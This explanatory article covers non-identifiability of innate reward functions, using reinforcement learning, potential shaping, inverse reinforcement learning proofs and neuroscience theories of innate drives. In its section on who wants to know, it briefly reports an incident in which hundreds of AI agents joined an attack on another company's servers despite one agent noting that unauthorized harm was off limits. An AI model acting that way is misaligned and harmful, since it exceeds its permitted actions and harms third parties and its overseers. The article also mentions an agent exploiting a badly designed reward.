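# Non-identifiability of innate reward functions from observed behavior

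## Innate reward, learned value and the attempt to infer one from behavior

An animal acts on what it finds rewarding or painful and on what it believes about the world. Its innate reward function covers the rewards and penalties it did not have to learn, such as the unpleasantness of pain. This function is hard to infer from behavior because many combinations of innate reward, learning and belief produce the same actions. When they do, an observer cannot tell which combination is the real one, however much behavior they see. This problem is called non-identifiability.

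A man who never eats shellfish may have always found the taste repellent. He may also avoid it because bad mussels made him ill when he was twelve, because he believes it is bad for his heart, or because he grew up in a religion that forbids it. An observer who watched all his meals for a year would see him decline shellfish whenever it was offered in all four cases. But his innate reward function contains something about shellfish only in the first case. In the other three, it may be identical to that of a friend who eats shellfish, and the two men differ because of their experiences, beliefs or upbringing.

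### Terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner comes to act in ways that get more reward. A state is the situation the learner is in, and an action is something it can do there. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, and the learner comes to maximize the total over time. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now. The learner then maximizes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now.

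Value is the learner's expectation of that sum from a given state or action onward. It is easy to confuse with reward, but the smell of a bakery may carry no reward and still have high value for someone who has learned that bread follows. Learned value can motivate as strongly as innate reward. In the standard account, the learner updates its value estimates using reward prediction errors. Each error is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value the learner had expected. A positive error raises the estimate, and a negative error, such as the large one produced by a bad plate of mussels, lowers it.

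A world model is the learner's beliefs, true or false, about what its actions lead to. A policy is the probability of each action in each state. An observer who watches behavior in one environment can learn at most the policy, however long they watch.

Given a reward function and a world model, one can compute a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behavior, which requires an assumption about how the agent turns reward into action. One assumption is that the agent always picks the best action. Another is softmax choice, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more frequent. A wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward function. For example, an observer who assumes that a clumsy darts player is skilled will conclude that the player likes hitting the wall.

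A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely, and partly identifiable if the data would only narrow the candidates to a smaller set. Two explanations are observationally equivalent for a kind of data if they predict the same data of that kind. The four stories about shellfish are equivalent for a year of dinners, but the person's response to a convincing leaflet on heart disease might distinguish the third from the rest.

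### From genes to adult behavior

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, describes how an adult animal comes to have its rewards. The genome sets off developmental programs that build innate reward circuits. The animal then learns in the one environment where it lives, and this learning refines the circuits and attaches value to things that no gene specifies. The resulting values and beliefs produce a policy, and the policy produces behavior, which is the only part of this process that an observer sees.

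Inferring an innate reward function from adult behavior takes two steps: inferring what the adult now wants and believes from its actions, and then inferring what the animal started with. The first step can succeed without the second. An analyst who fitted a reward function to a banker's behavior would very likely find a large reward for money, and the fit might be excellent, but money is not an innate reward. Mineault and colleagues mention the suggestion that it acquires its value from food and other primary goods, as a bell does when dinner follows it. The gap is wider in songbirds. Young birds memorize an older tutor's song, and dopamine neurons in their brains then fire more when their own singing is closer to that memory than expected. The adult bird's reward for a particular melody is therefore learned, and the bird inherits something more like a rule for acquiring such a reward.

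According to the roadmap, innate rewards strongly constrain learned ones. A given set of innate rewards therefore can't produce every kind of adult, so adult behavior carries some information about the innate rewards, though it is hard to determine how much.

People have used "innate" to mean present at birth, universal in a species, fixed by genes, or unlearned, and a trait can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. Sexual desire develops years after birth without anyone teaching it, while a newborn may already have learned something in the womb. Genes also never act without an environment, which was one point in the long dispute between the ethologist Konrad Lorenz and the psychologist Daniel Lehrman. Here an innate reward is one that develops without the animal having learned it. This definition allows for late onset, variation between individuals, and dependence on food,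 warmth and other ordinary conditions of growth. The boundary is still not sharp, because experience may change the strength of an innate drive without creating it.

### Who wants to know

Ethologists, who study animal behavior in its natural setting, ask which habits each generation of a species has to learn. Behavioral economists ask whether people's dislike of risk and loss is a basic taste or follows from something else. Page (2026) approaches such questions through engineering, arguing in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* that the practical problems of designing AI agents help explain why human minds work as they do. Neuroscientists also have a medical reason to study these questions. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research, suggests in an essay for Asterisk that addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression can be seen as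 failures of the brain's internal teaching signals.

AI researchers have taken an interest more recently. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador presents the brain as an example of a small set of wants keeping lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. He contrasts it with an incident in July 2026, when some 700 AI agents at OpenAI joined an attack on another company's servers. One agent had written that they should do no unauthorized harm, but then carried on. In the vocabulary above, the fact was in the agent's world model but made no difference to its policy. Mineault and colleagues hope that researchers could infer human reward functions and build the useful parts into AI systems, leaving out aggression and power-seeking. That plan depends heavily on distinguishing innate rewards from learned values. If kindness comes mostly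 from upbringing, a machine with human innate rewards but no human childhood might not become kind.

### Two subsystems

*Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post in AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, gives the most developed proposal about where in the brain innate rewards originate. It divides the brain according to whether each part learns from scratch. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains species-specific circuits built by the genome and sends the Learning Subsystem the signals it learns from, including reward. According to Byrnes, people learn human behaviors and squirrels learn to bury nuts because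 their similar learning algorithms receive different rewards.

The argument for separate hardware is that a genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a category learned during life. Mice, for example, flee from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The visual cortex may well learn to represent such shapes, but genes cannot determine which of its neurons will do so. An inborn reaction therefore needs its own inborn detector. For vision, the Steering Subsystem has one in the superior colliculus, in the midbrain.

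Byrnes uses "innate drives" to mean the components of the reward function that the Steering Subsystem supplies. *My AGI safety research*, the 2024 edition of a yearly review, describes them as roughly equivalent to the reward function in reinforcement learning. They differ from goals, such as wanting to get out of debt, which require both innate drives and a great deal of learned content. Byrnes also doesn't expect the drives to match the words people have for motives. He thinks a learner needs an innate drive for curiosity early on, but an experienced agent may seek out surprises because it has learned that doing so is useful. The two kinds of curiosity can look the same to an observer.

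Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, allow an inborn circuit to respond to things no gene could anticipate, such as professional disgrace. Marblestone explains them with spiders in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. A small dark thing scuttling toward the body sets off an innate flinch. Using input from the learned world model, a predictor gradually learns which neurons are active before flinches, and eventually the word "spider" is enough to set it off. Shame would work the same way. If this is right, the man whose religion forbids shellfish is acting on an innate reward after all, one concerned with other people's disapproval, which his upbringing attached to a food.

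Marblestone's case for studying the Steering Subsystem starts from the three ingredients of modern machine learning: architectures, learning rules, and training signals (the loss or reward functions that define what the system should learn). Marblestone thinks that engineers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third, and that much of what evolution shaped was the training signals. Rewards for survival and reproduction alone would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards for warmth, play, exploration and company, suited to each species' niche.

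In Asterisk, Marblestone cites two findings as evidence. A 2023 study in *Nature* found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and the fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of its learning center. Both findings fit the theory, but the first is weaker evidence than it looks. Those regions also control breathing, body temperature, hormones and reflexes, so their many cell types need not mean many kinds of reward. The fly evidence is more relevant because those neurons feed directly into learning. Marblestone says Byrnes's theory is far from validated in its details, and expects that testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. The 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research* compares applying the neuroscience to wading waist-deep through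 mud, and Byrnes found this the harder half of the work.

The two-subsystem picture gives innate reward a location in the brain, so biologists can look for it directly. But it also implies that innate reward is hard to infer from behavior, because most of the brain and a lifetime of learning lie between the two.

The 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues proposes to infer what it calls the brain's loss functions by comparing brain activity with artificial networks trained on known tasks, working back from reward signals or behavior, and cataloguing evolutionarily old drives. Mineault and colleagues put identifiability first among the obstacles. They also say that inverse reinforcement learning works only for small sets of states, under assumptions that probably fail for brains, and that there is surprisingly little research on how brains encode intrinsic rewards. They would combine behavior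 with neural recordings, hoping that each will help rule out reward functions that the other can't.

### If there is no single reward function

All of this assumes that the brain has a reward function. Some neuroscientists dislike applying the term reinforcement learning to brains, because it suggests that reward lies in the environment and that the brain maximizes an exponentially discounted sum. Others use the term in the psychologist Edward Thorndike's older sense, which means little more than that actions with good results tend to recur. A more specific objection is that the brain's reward cannot be a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that the brain has several objective functions and needs all of them to work. The roadmap lists similar departures from the textbook account: rewards have many components, weaken as the body's needs are met, and change over a lifetime.

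Dependence on the body is the best understood of these. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a theory in which reward is the reduction of a drive. Write hᵢ for the current level of some bodily variable, such as water or blood sugar, and hᵢ* for its ideal level. The drive is d = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/n), a measure of how far the body is from its ideal, and the reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after. Suppose that m = 3 and n = 2, and that a meal supplies 3 units of food and no water. Its reward then depends on who is eating:

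| Deficits before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 9, water 0 | 27.00 | 14.70 | 12.30 |
| Food 4, water 0 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| Food 4, water 4 | 11.31 | 8.06 | 3.25 |
| Food 0, water 0 | 0.00 | 5.20 | −5.20 |

Hunger makes the meal worth more, thirst makes it worth less, and a full stomach makes it a punishment. The same formula also produces caution. The hungriest animal in the table would get a reward of 12.30 from a certain 3 units, but only 10.90 on average from an even chance of 6 units or nothing. An economist would record this as risk aversion, but it comes entirely from a drive that rises ever more steeply with need, without any separate distaste for risk.

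If the state includes the condition of the body, one fixed reward function still covers the whole table. But an observer usually sees the food and not the body's deficits, and so must also guess at a hidden variable. The theory itself adds another ambiguity. Yoshida and colleagues restate a proof that, for any discount factor below 1, maximizing the discounted sum of drive reductions is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of drives. An animal rewarded for reducing its drives will therefore make the same choices as one penalized for every moment of need. This is one instance of the equivalences that mathematicians have proved for whole families of reward functions.

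Rewards that change over a lifetime can be handled similarly, by including age in the state and treating what is innate as a schedule of rewards. This limits the data for each age, because an animal goes through a stage such as adolescence only once.

A reward with multiple components is harder to infer. If the brain trades off hunger against company at fixed rates, the weighted sum is an ordinary single reward. Behavior can reveal at most that sum, because a strong drive with a small weight has the same effect as a weak drive with a large one. If the rates shift with circumstances that the observer can record, those circumstances can be included in the state. But the brain may not trade off its drives consistently at all. In that case, its behavior does not maximize any reward function, but an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm will still return one without warning.

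Some unlearned signals in the brain determine what learning strengthens or weakens. Even if these signals can't be reduced to a single number, one can still ask which of them, if they had been different, would have led the adult to behave differently in the same surroundings, and which would have changed the adult's behavior only once the surroundings changed.

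## Proofs that different rewards produce the same behavior in a known environment

An observer who knows everything about an animal except its reward function still can't work out that function from the animal's behavior. This observer knows the animal's discount factor and its world model, which is accurate, and has watched long enough to know its whole policy. Mathematicians have proved exactly which reward functions remain possible, and some of them describe very different animals. Biologists never know as much as this observer, and anyone who must also guess at the animal's beliefs has even more explanations to choose from.

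The proofs treat the animal's world as a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

### Zero points and units

An animal that gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action to another. If the reward is c per step and the discount factor is γ, every policy earns c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and the constant ones are always among them. A salmon's struggle upstream is therefore consistent with the salmon being indifferent to everything. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another trivial solution, in which the animal is rewarded only for doing what it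 in fact does, so the salmon would swim upstream because it finds swimming upstream rewarding.

The constant reward fits only if the observer assumes that the animal always picks a best action, because when all actions tie, any of them is best. Under softmax choice, tied actions are equally likely, so a salmon with a constant reward would wander at random. The observer can learn more under softmax choice because the frequencies of the actions show how much better one action is than another. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the constant-reward example has misled people into thinking that rewards are never identifiable.

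Adding a constant c to a reward that already varies does not change behavior. With discount factor γ, every policy gains the same c/(1 − γ), so the differences between actions stay the same. This holds only if the animal gets the constant in every state, including after death. If a positive constant stops at death, it becomes a bonus for each step of life, and the animal should take fewer risks.

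Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best actions unchanged. Under softmax choice, doubling the rewards also doubles the differences in value between actions, so the animal chooses more consistently. But an observer rarely knows how noisy an animal's choices are, and doubling both the reward and the noise changes nothing they can see. From choices alone, they may be able to establish that a mouse dislikes a shock as much as missing three food pellets, but not that the shock is worse for this mouse than for its neighbor.

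Shifting and rescaling a reward function is like converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit. An observer who doesn't know the zero point or the unit can still tell which situations the animal finds better, and how large the differences between them are relative to one another.

### Potential shaping

A more serious ambiguity emerged from work on an engineering problem. Engineers often give a learning machine extra rewards for progress, and the machine may then collect these rewards and neglect the task. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that drove in circles because its reward was badly designed. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards avoid this problem. Their answer is to add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step, where Φ is any function of states.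 Φ is rather like altitude, in that the machine gains reward going up and loses it coming down.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra reward along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and later terms cancel the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. Because γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks toward zero as T grows, so the infinite sum is −Φ(s₀).

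If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, shaping the reward with a potential function Φ changes that value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The term Φ(s) depends only on the state the animal is already in, so it shifts the value of every available action equally and the best action stays the same. Under softmax choice, the shift multiplies each action's exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the exponentials are divided by their sum to give probabilities.

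Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment.

If Φ is the animal's value function V, the shaped reward is r + γV(next state) − V(current state), which is the reward prediction error. An animal whose innate rewards matched a second animal's prediction errors would therefore behave the same way as the second animal, even though its reward function would already contain everything the second animal had learned to expect. Potential shaping can move value from learned predictions into innate reward, or the reverse, without changing what the animal does.

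### A burrow and a field

A small animal lives in a burrow beside a field. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the other place, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. The first version of this animal, which we call the grazer, gets a reward of 1 for each step in the field and 0 for each step in the burrow.

Shaping the grazer's reward with Φ(field) = 10 and Φ(burrow) = 0 gives the reward of a different animal, the bolter. Leaving the burrow brings the bolter 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and returning brings 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9. Staying in the field brings 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and staying in the burrow still brings 0. The bolter gets nothing from being in the field, but it loves leaving the burrow and hates going back.

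The best policy for either animal is to go to the field and stay there. For the grazer this makes the field worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the burrow worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. For the bolter the field is worth 0 and the burrow 9. The value of a move is its reward plus 0.9 times the value of the place it leads to:

| Move | Grazer's reward | Bolter's reward | Value to grazer | Value to bolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
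| Leave the burrow | 0 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Stay in the field | 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Return to the burrow | 1 | −9 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

For both animals, in both places, the move that leads to the field is worth 0.9 more than the alternative. If they follow softmax choice with a noise level of 1, each makes that move 71 percent of the time, because 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)) is about 0.71. An observer could watch them for years without telling them apart. The difference would still matter to a biologist, because one animal is drawn to open ground and the other has something like claustrophobia.

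### A reward for every policy

For any softmax policy, we can quickly find a reward that fits it perfectly if we use a more exact version of softmax choice, in which the animal allows for the randomness of its own future choices and counts variety as slightly rewarding in itself. The value of a state is then V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the sum is over actions and λ is the noise level. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that economists reached the same equations from a different starting point. The economists assumed that the decision maker always picks the best option, but that passing influences the observer can't see make the choices look random.

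Suppose λ = 1 and the reward for each action is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the animal takes it. If every state has a value of 0, there is no future value to add, so Q(s, a) = log π(a|s). The value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(log π(a|s)) over all actions. This sum is the total probability, 1, so the value is 0, as assumed. The softmax probabilities are exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s), the policy the observer started with.

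For the burrow and the field, this gives a reward of about −0.34 for any move that leads to the field and −1.24 for any that leads to the burrow. The difference is again 0.9. An animal with this reward needs no foresight, because its preference for each act exactly matches how often it performs the act. It behaves just like the grazer and the bolter.

The recipe doesn't use the environment or the discount factor, and it works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even one whose probabilities were chosen by rolling dice. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the fitted reward is the real one, or even that the animal was pursuing anything.

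Cao and colleagues proved that the log-probability reward belongs to a family, and they described the whole family. Take a policy in which every action has positive probability, and choose any function v of states at all. Exactly one reward function produces that policy and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(next state)]

Here E is the average over the states that might follow action a. The formula comes from rearranging softmax choice, in which λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) equals the reward plus γE[V(next state)]. The harder part is to show that an animal with reward f has the value function v. Cao and colleagues take the difference between v and the true value function, and show that its largest value is at most γ times itself and its smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, both must be zero, so v is the true value function.

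Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. The example of the burrow and the field has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free.

The policy therefore carries no information about v. An observer can assign any value to each state, and some reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy. The grazer's value is 10 in the field and 9 in the burrow, while the bolter's is 0 in the field and 9 in the burrow, even though the bolter usually leaves the burrow. If value is a guide to how well an animal's life is going, an observer can't tell from its everyday choices where it is thriving.

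Choosing v = 0 gives back the log-probability reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly make a choice of this kind. In these methods, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which amounts to assuming that the animal is shortsighted.

### Assumptions that pick out one reward

Economists have usually dealt with the n free numbers by assuming the reward of one action in each state, often setting it to zero. These n assumed rewards determine the rest. Sometimes there is a good reason for the assumption. Rawat and Rust discuss a study of people reading serialized fiction, in which Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who gave up got nothing further from the story. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits perfectly.

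Suppose an economist studies the grazer and assumes that staying put is always worth zero. The calculation then has only one solution, which is the bolter's reward function rather than the grazer's: 9 for leaving the burrow and −9 for returning.

A biologist might assume instead that rewards belong to places and that moving between them is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In this environment, the value gap of 0.9 must then equal 0.9 times the difference in reward between the field and the burrow. That difference is therefore 1, so the biologist recovers the grazer's rewards up to a constant. Cao and colleagues work out when rewards of this type are identifiable. But the biologist would have inferred the same rewards from watching a bolter. Both analysts get a unique answer from the same records, and neither can tell from those records whose assumption is right.

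A deadline can help identify the reward without any such assumption. The proof of potential shaping relied on γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinking to zero, which happens only if life goes on indefinitely. Kim and colleagues showed that in predictable environments, a known last step can make the reward identifiable up to a constant, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with randomness. The reward must stay the same over time, the observer must know the final state's value, and the animal's actions must have varied enough effects.

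Suppose the grazer and the bolter are both in the burrow with one step left and no reward after it. The grazer would reach the field too late to enjoy it, so it leaves half the time. The bolter gets its reward of 9 immediately, so it almost always leaves. But very few animals know which step is their last, and an observer would have to be sure that these two did.

### Sorting data by the ambiguity they leave

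*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general way to compare kinds of data. It builds on *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

A data source can be modeled as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are observationally equivalent for that source, and belong to the same group, if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Every possible reward function belongs to exactly one group. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if any two reward functions that produce the same data under f also produce the same data under g.

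A quantity computed from data can't narrow down the reward any further than the data can. For example, the share of its day that an animal spends in the field is determined by its policy and the environment, so it gives no information about the reward beyond what the policy gives. Combining two sources of data can narrow down the reward further than either source alone, because two rewards then remain indistinguishable only if neither source can tell them apart.

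The same test applies to uses of a reward function. If someone wants to compute g from an inferred reward, the data are good enough if all rewards that produce the same data also give the same g. This may not require finding the true reward.

Skalse and Abate applied this to the usual assumptions about choice. Their results involve one more change to the reward, S′-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If digging finds a beetle half the time, a reward of 2 for the beetle is equivalent to a reward of 1 for digging. Rewards for outcomes that never happen can take any value.

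| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The softmax policy and its noise level | Potential shaping and redistribution among outcomes |
| How every possible policy ranks | The same, plus positive rescaling |
| All the best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

Each row leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the one above it. Data from a perfect decision maker come last because they show which action is best but not by how much. In the burrow and field example, with rewards only for places, an animal that always goes to the field and stays there shows only that the field is at least as good as the burrow. The mistakes of the animal that goes there 71 percent of the time reveal the exact difference between the two. If the animal never makes mistakes and always breaks ties the same way, the observer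 can't even tell which other actions would have been equally good.

### When the leftover ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the animal's circumstances stay the same. Skalse and Abate proved that if an animal follows softmax choice, all rewards that fit its policy rank the possible policies in that environment in the same order. The grazer's and the bolter's rewards therefore give the same ranking, from best to worst, of ways to live beside this field. An engineer who only wants a robot to imitate an animal in the same place could use either reward.

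Some changes to the rewards leave the two functions predicting the same behavior. Suppose someone puts nuts in the burrow that add a reward of 2 for each step that begins there. The grazer and the bolter then both prefer the burrow, by 0.9 in each place. In general, if two reward functions differ by potential shaping, adding the same known reward to both leaves them differing by the same shaping, so their predictions still agree. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that the same holds for a wider class of predictions. To predict the effect of the nuts, the observer has to know how much reward they give the animal.

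Prediction fails when the effects of actions change. Suppose someone rebuilds the burrow so that its exit loops back inside, and both animals learn this. If the grazer is out in the field, staying there is worth a total of 10. Returning is worth a total of 1, because it could never get out again, so it stays. For the bolter, each use of the exit brings 9, so running the loop forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Returning from the field is therefore worth −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72, while staying there forever is worth 0, so the bolter returns and runs the loop for the rest of its life.

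This depends on what the bolter gets the 9 for. If it is for reaching the field, the loop brings no reward, and the bolter stays outside with the grazer. Potential shaping in its original form ties the extra reward to the state the animal reaches, so the proof by Ng and colleagues holds for any layout of the burrow. The bolter runs the loop only if its reward is for the act of using the exit. While the exit always led to the field, rewarding the act was equivalent to rewarding arrival in the field, and observing a policy can't reveal this kind of redistribution.

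Rawat and Rust recount an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which the difference showed up in a simulated four-legged ant. One common method inferred a reward from demonstrations of walking, but that reward depended on how the original body worked. When the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs, it failed completely. A second method modeled the shaping term separately and tried to remove it. With the remaining reward, the ant learned to crawl. The proof behind the second method assumes that actions have predictable effects and that rewards depend only on states, so it relies on an assumption much like the biologist's.

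A change in patience also separates rewards that used to agree. Keep the original burrow and the original rewards, and change only γ. The grazer's value gap is γ, while the bolter's is 9(1 − γ):

| Discount factor | Grazer chooses the field | Bolter chooses the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.99 | 73% | 52% |

With more patience, the grazer prefers the field slightly more strongly, while the bolter becomes almost indifferent, because it loses 9 by going back but recovers nearly all of that by leaving again one step later.

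Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, the greatest distance possible. They proved that for any policy and any change in what actions lead to, however slight, some pairs of rewards that fit the policy in the old environment have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new one. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, provided the animal's actions affect what happens next.

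The reason is that the old data put no limit on how large some rewards can be. If the exit has never led back into the burrow, an observer can't rule out a reward or penalty of a million for that outcome. Even a tiny chance of the outcome would then outweigh everything else in the animal's life. Real animals are probably less extreme, since neurons can fire only so fast and a reward signal must have some maximum. With a firm limit on rewards, a small enough change in what actions lead to could alter the total reward for any policy only slightly. But the limit would have to come from physiology, because it can't be inferred from the policy. Even with a limit, a change as large as the loop would still make the grazer and the bolter behave differently.

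## Proofs that unknown beliefs allow still more rewards

The observer of the grazer and the bolter knew what both animals believed about their world. Most observers don't know what an animal believes, so they must infer both its beliefs and its rewards from the same behavior.

The world of the burrow and the field, with two states and two actions, has four unknown rewards and only two observable choice probabilities. Unknown beliefs add four transition probabilities, which are the animal's estimates of how likely each action in each state is to leave it in the field. The discount factor brings the total to nine unknowns. In general, n states and k actions give nk rewards and nk(n − 1) transition probabilities. With ten states and three actions, there are 301 unknowns, 270 of which are beliefs, and 20 observable choice probabilities.

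### A forager and a berry

A forager can eat a berry or leave it. Leaving it is worth 0. The taste is worth 4, but the forager believes that one berry in ten causes an illness worth −50. The expected value of eating is therefore 4 − 0.1 × 50 = −1. Under softmax choice with a noise level of 1, the forager eats 1/(1 + e), or about 27 percent, of the berries it finds.

A second forager likes the taste just as much. It believes that half the berries cause illness, but illness would lower its reward by only 10, so eating is worth 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1. A third forager expects no illness but dislikes the taste, which it values at −1. All three eat about 27 percent of the berries. So does any forager for which t − pc = −1, where t is the value of the taste, p is the believed risk of illness and c is the reward lost to illness. An observer can pick any t above −1 and any p above zero and find a c that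 fits.

Part of this ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the beliefs, because rewards can be redistributed among outcomes, moving the penalty for illness into the reward for taste. The observer can then resolve it by watching the forager choose among berries with different risks. Suppose a second kind of berry tastes the same, and the first forager believes that one in five causes illness. Eating it is worth 4 − 0.2 × 50 = −6. The extra risk of 0.1 lowers the value by 5, so the penalty for illness must be 50. This calculation fails if the observer doesn't know the beliefs, because the same drop from −1 to −6 fits the second forager, provided it believes that the new berry always causes illness.

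Changing what the foragers believe would separate them:

| What the forager comes to believe | First eats | Second eats | Third eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| The berries are safe | 98% | 98% | 27% |
| The risk is half what it thought | 82% | 82% | 27% |
| The risk is 5 percent | 82% | 97% | 27% or less |

Convincing the foragers that the berries are safe separates the third from the other two, but not the first from the second. Halving the risk doesn't separate those two either, because halving p halves pc for both. The experimenter can tell them apart by getting them to believe the risk is the same, or by making the illness certain, so that beliefs about risk no longer matter. If a meal worth 20 always caused the illness, the second forager would usually accept it, at a net value of 10, and the first would refuse, at −30.

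These tests work only if the experimenter knows that the foragers have learned the lesson, which again requires knowing their beliefs. The foragers may also learn from experience. If one berry in ten really does cause illness, the second forager should gradually discover this and end up eating 95 percent of the berries, while the first goes on eating 27 percent. A forager that never eats a berry can't correct its beliefs this way.

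### The same problem in economics

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices among bets are consistent in certain ways, they reveal both the person's probabilities and utilities (the economists' counterpart of rewards). This solves the problem of unknown beliefs only if a prize is worth the same to the person whatever else happens.

Suppose a farmer is indifferent between winning $100 if the summer is wet and winning $100 if it is dry. Under Savage's method, we would conclude that the farmer thinks the two are equally likely. But the farmer may think a wet summer has only a 25 percent chance, and value money three times as much in a wet summer because the harvest will fail. Since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1, the farmer would still be indifferent. Once utility can depend on the state of the world, choices reveal only the product of probability and utility. The first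 two foragers differ in this way, since the second believes the risk is five times as high but has a penalty one fifth as large.

Economists met the problem again when they began to model decisions with long-term consequences, such as schooling, retirement and having children. John Rust showed in 1994 that such models are in general not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly which assumptions would identify them. In their two-period model, a person chooses among several options in each period. The economist has to assume the discount factor, the distribution of temporary influences on choice, and how much the person values one reference option both now and later. For each set of assumptions, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data.

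Any model of a person who plans ahead therefore has a counterpart without foresight that predicts the same observed behavior, a result Magnac and Thesmar credit to the economist Charles Manski. The log-probability reward gave such a counterpart for the grazer. The first and third foragers are another example, if the illness comes the day after the berry.

With the discount factor and the passing influences fixed, the data do identify the difference in value between some pairs of plans. If resting is the reference option, an economist can learn how much more someone values working this year and resting next year than resting in both years. But the economist still can't tell how much of that difference comes from the work itself and how much from what it leads to.

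All of this ambiguity remains when Magnac and Thesmar assume that people's beliefs are correct. Manski has argued that economists should measure beliefs directly, by using surveys to ask people for the percent chance of an event such as losing their job within a year. If the first forager answered 10 percent and the second answered 50 percent, we could tell them apart. But animals can't answer surveys, and people can misreport their beliefs or state beliefs that may differ from the ones that guide their actions.

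Economists can also fix the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They inferred what servers believed about their chances with each serve direction from the directions they chose, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained their suboptimal play. But this conclusion depends on the assumed reward, because if a server enjoyed hitting spectacular serves down the middle, the researchers would mistake that enjoyment for a false belief about how often such serves win. The rules of tennis make the assumed reward fairly safe, but a biologist looking for innate rewards has no such rules to start from.

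### Assuming that beliefs are true

The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs equal the true probabilities. The observer counts how often each outcome follows each action and treats these frequencies as the agent's beliefs. In the world of the burrow and the field, this removes four of the nine unknowns.

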